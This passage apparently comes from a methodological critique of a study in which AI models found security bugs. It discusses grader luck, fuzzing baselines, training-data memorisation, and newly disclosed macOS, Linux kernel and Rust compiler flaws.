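With 1,000 tries, a run can still pass by luck. If one ordinary input in 1,000 happened to make the two versions differ, a run that submitted 1,000 such inputs would pass 63% of the time, and at least one of three runs would pass 95% of the time. Two results suggest that such luck was rare: fuzzing found nothing when run blind, and the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 found only one bug using code review. Neither result is conclusive, because both methods may have submitted far fewer than 1,000 inputs. Sending 1,000 ordinary files per bug to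 the grader would test this directly.

Allowing 1,000 inputs also makes the test easier than a real search. A maintainer has no patched version to compare with, so someone would have to decide which of the 1,000 outputs is wrong. The pass counts alone don't show how many inputs the model usually needed.

#### What the weak fuzzing result rules out

Logic bugs rarely crash a program, so a fuzzer needs other checks to detect them. Antipov (2026), in *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы*, a Russian report on the study, explains that the model wrote these checks. A score of zero could therefore mean that the fuzzer never triggered a bug, or that it did and the check missed it. Bad checks were probably not the only problem, because fuzzing still found just one bug when the model knew the rule to check.

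The result makes it unlikely that this kind of fuzzing would have found many of the same bugs. Fuzzing might still have found them with longer runs, better starting files or by comparing two programs that should give the same answer. The result also has little bearing on memory errors, which a crash detector catches well, or on Groß's near-tie between fuzzing and AI.

Antipov reports without comment that 13 bugs were credited to symbolic execution, but Pogorelec explains that the model found them while reading the source code and that the symbolic execution tool confirmed only two. Most of the credit therefore belongs to code review.

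#### Memory and newer models

Because the 21 bugs were public, a model might remember them from its training data. The researchers tested this by asking each of nine models about all 21 bugs without showing it any code. Antipov reports that newer models remembered some of them. If Mythos 5 had remembered four and found all four in the blind trials, its score on the rest would be 7 of 17, or 41% instead of 52%. (The number four is only an illustration.)

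Asking a model to describe a bug is a reasonable check for memorisation, but it can miss weaker memorisation. A model may be unable to describe the bug and still recognise the faulty line when shown the code. Testing on bugs disclosed after the model's training would be safer.

Memorization matters most when comparing models. In blind code review, Sonnet 4.5 found one bug, Opus 4.5 found five, Opus 5.5 found 13 and Mythos 5.2 found 15. The rise from one to 15 is far too large to be luck, but newer models may be both more skilled and more likely to have been trained on text about the bugs. The gap between 13 and 15 is too small to rank the two newest models.

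#### The other 316 bugs

The blind scores may also understate what the models can do. Besides the 21 target bugs, the runs found 316 others. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 189 of these were already known or fixed and that Anthropic is reporting the other 127. A run that found three of these bugs but missed its target counted as a failure.

The 189 bugs are good evidence of real skill, since other people had already identified them. Even if the other 127 all proved false, 60% of the 316 would still be real. But we can't calculate a false-alarm rate from the 316, because it counts only bugs and not everything the models reported. The researchers used the patched programs to grade inputs. Running the same code review on those programs would show how often the model reports a bug that has already been fixed.

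The study's new discoveries don't depend on the benchmark. One was a macOS flaw that let any local user take full control of the machine. Apple has fixed it and attributes it to a race condition, an error that depends on the timing of events. Informal proofs also revealed more than 100 errors in the part of the Linux kernel that checks small programs before they run, and at least one let a local user gain extra privileges. Kernel developers have been releasing fixes.

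Claude found a bug in the Rust compiler that let a five-line program read memory after releasing it, which the language is supposed to prevent. Anthropic's Nicholas Carlini, who is not a Rust expert, asked experienced Rust developers to check the example before he filed it. Other developers then traced the bug to a change in April 2019. Anthropic counts several dozen such problems in Rust, some already fixed, and Carlini is holding back more candidates until someone has checked them.
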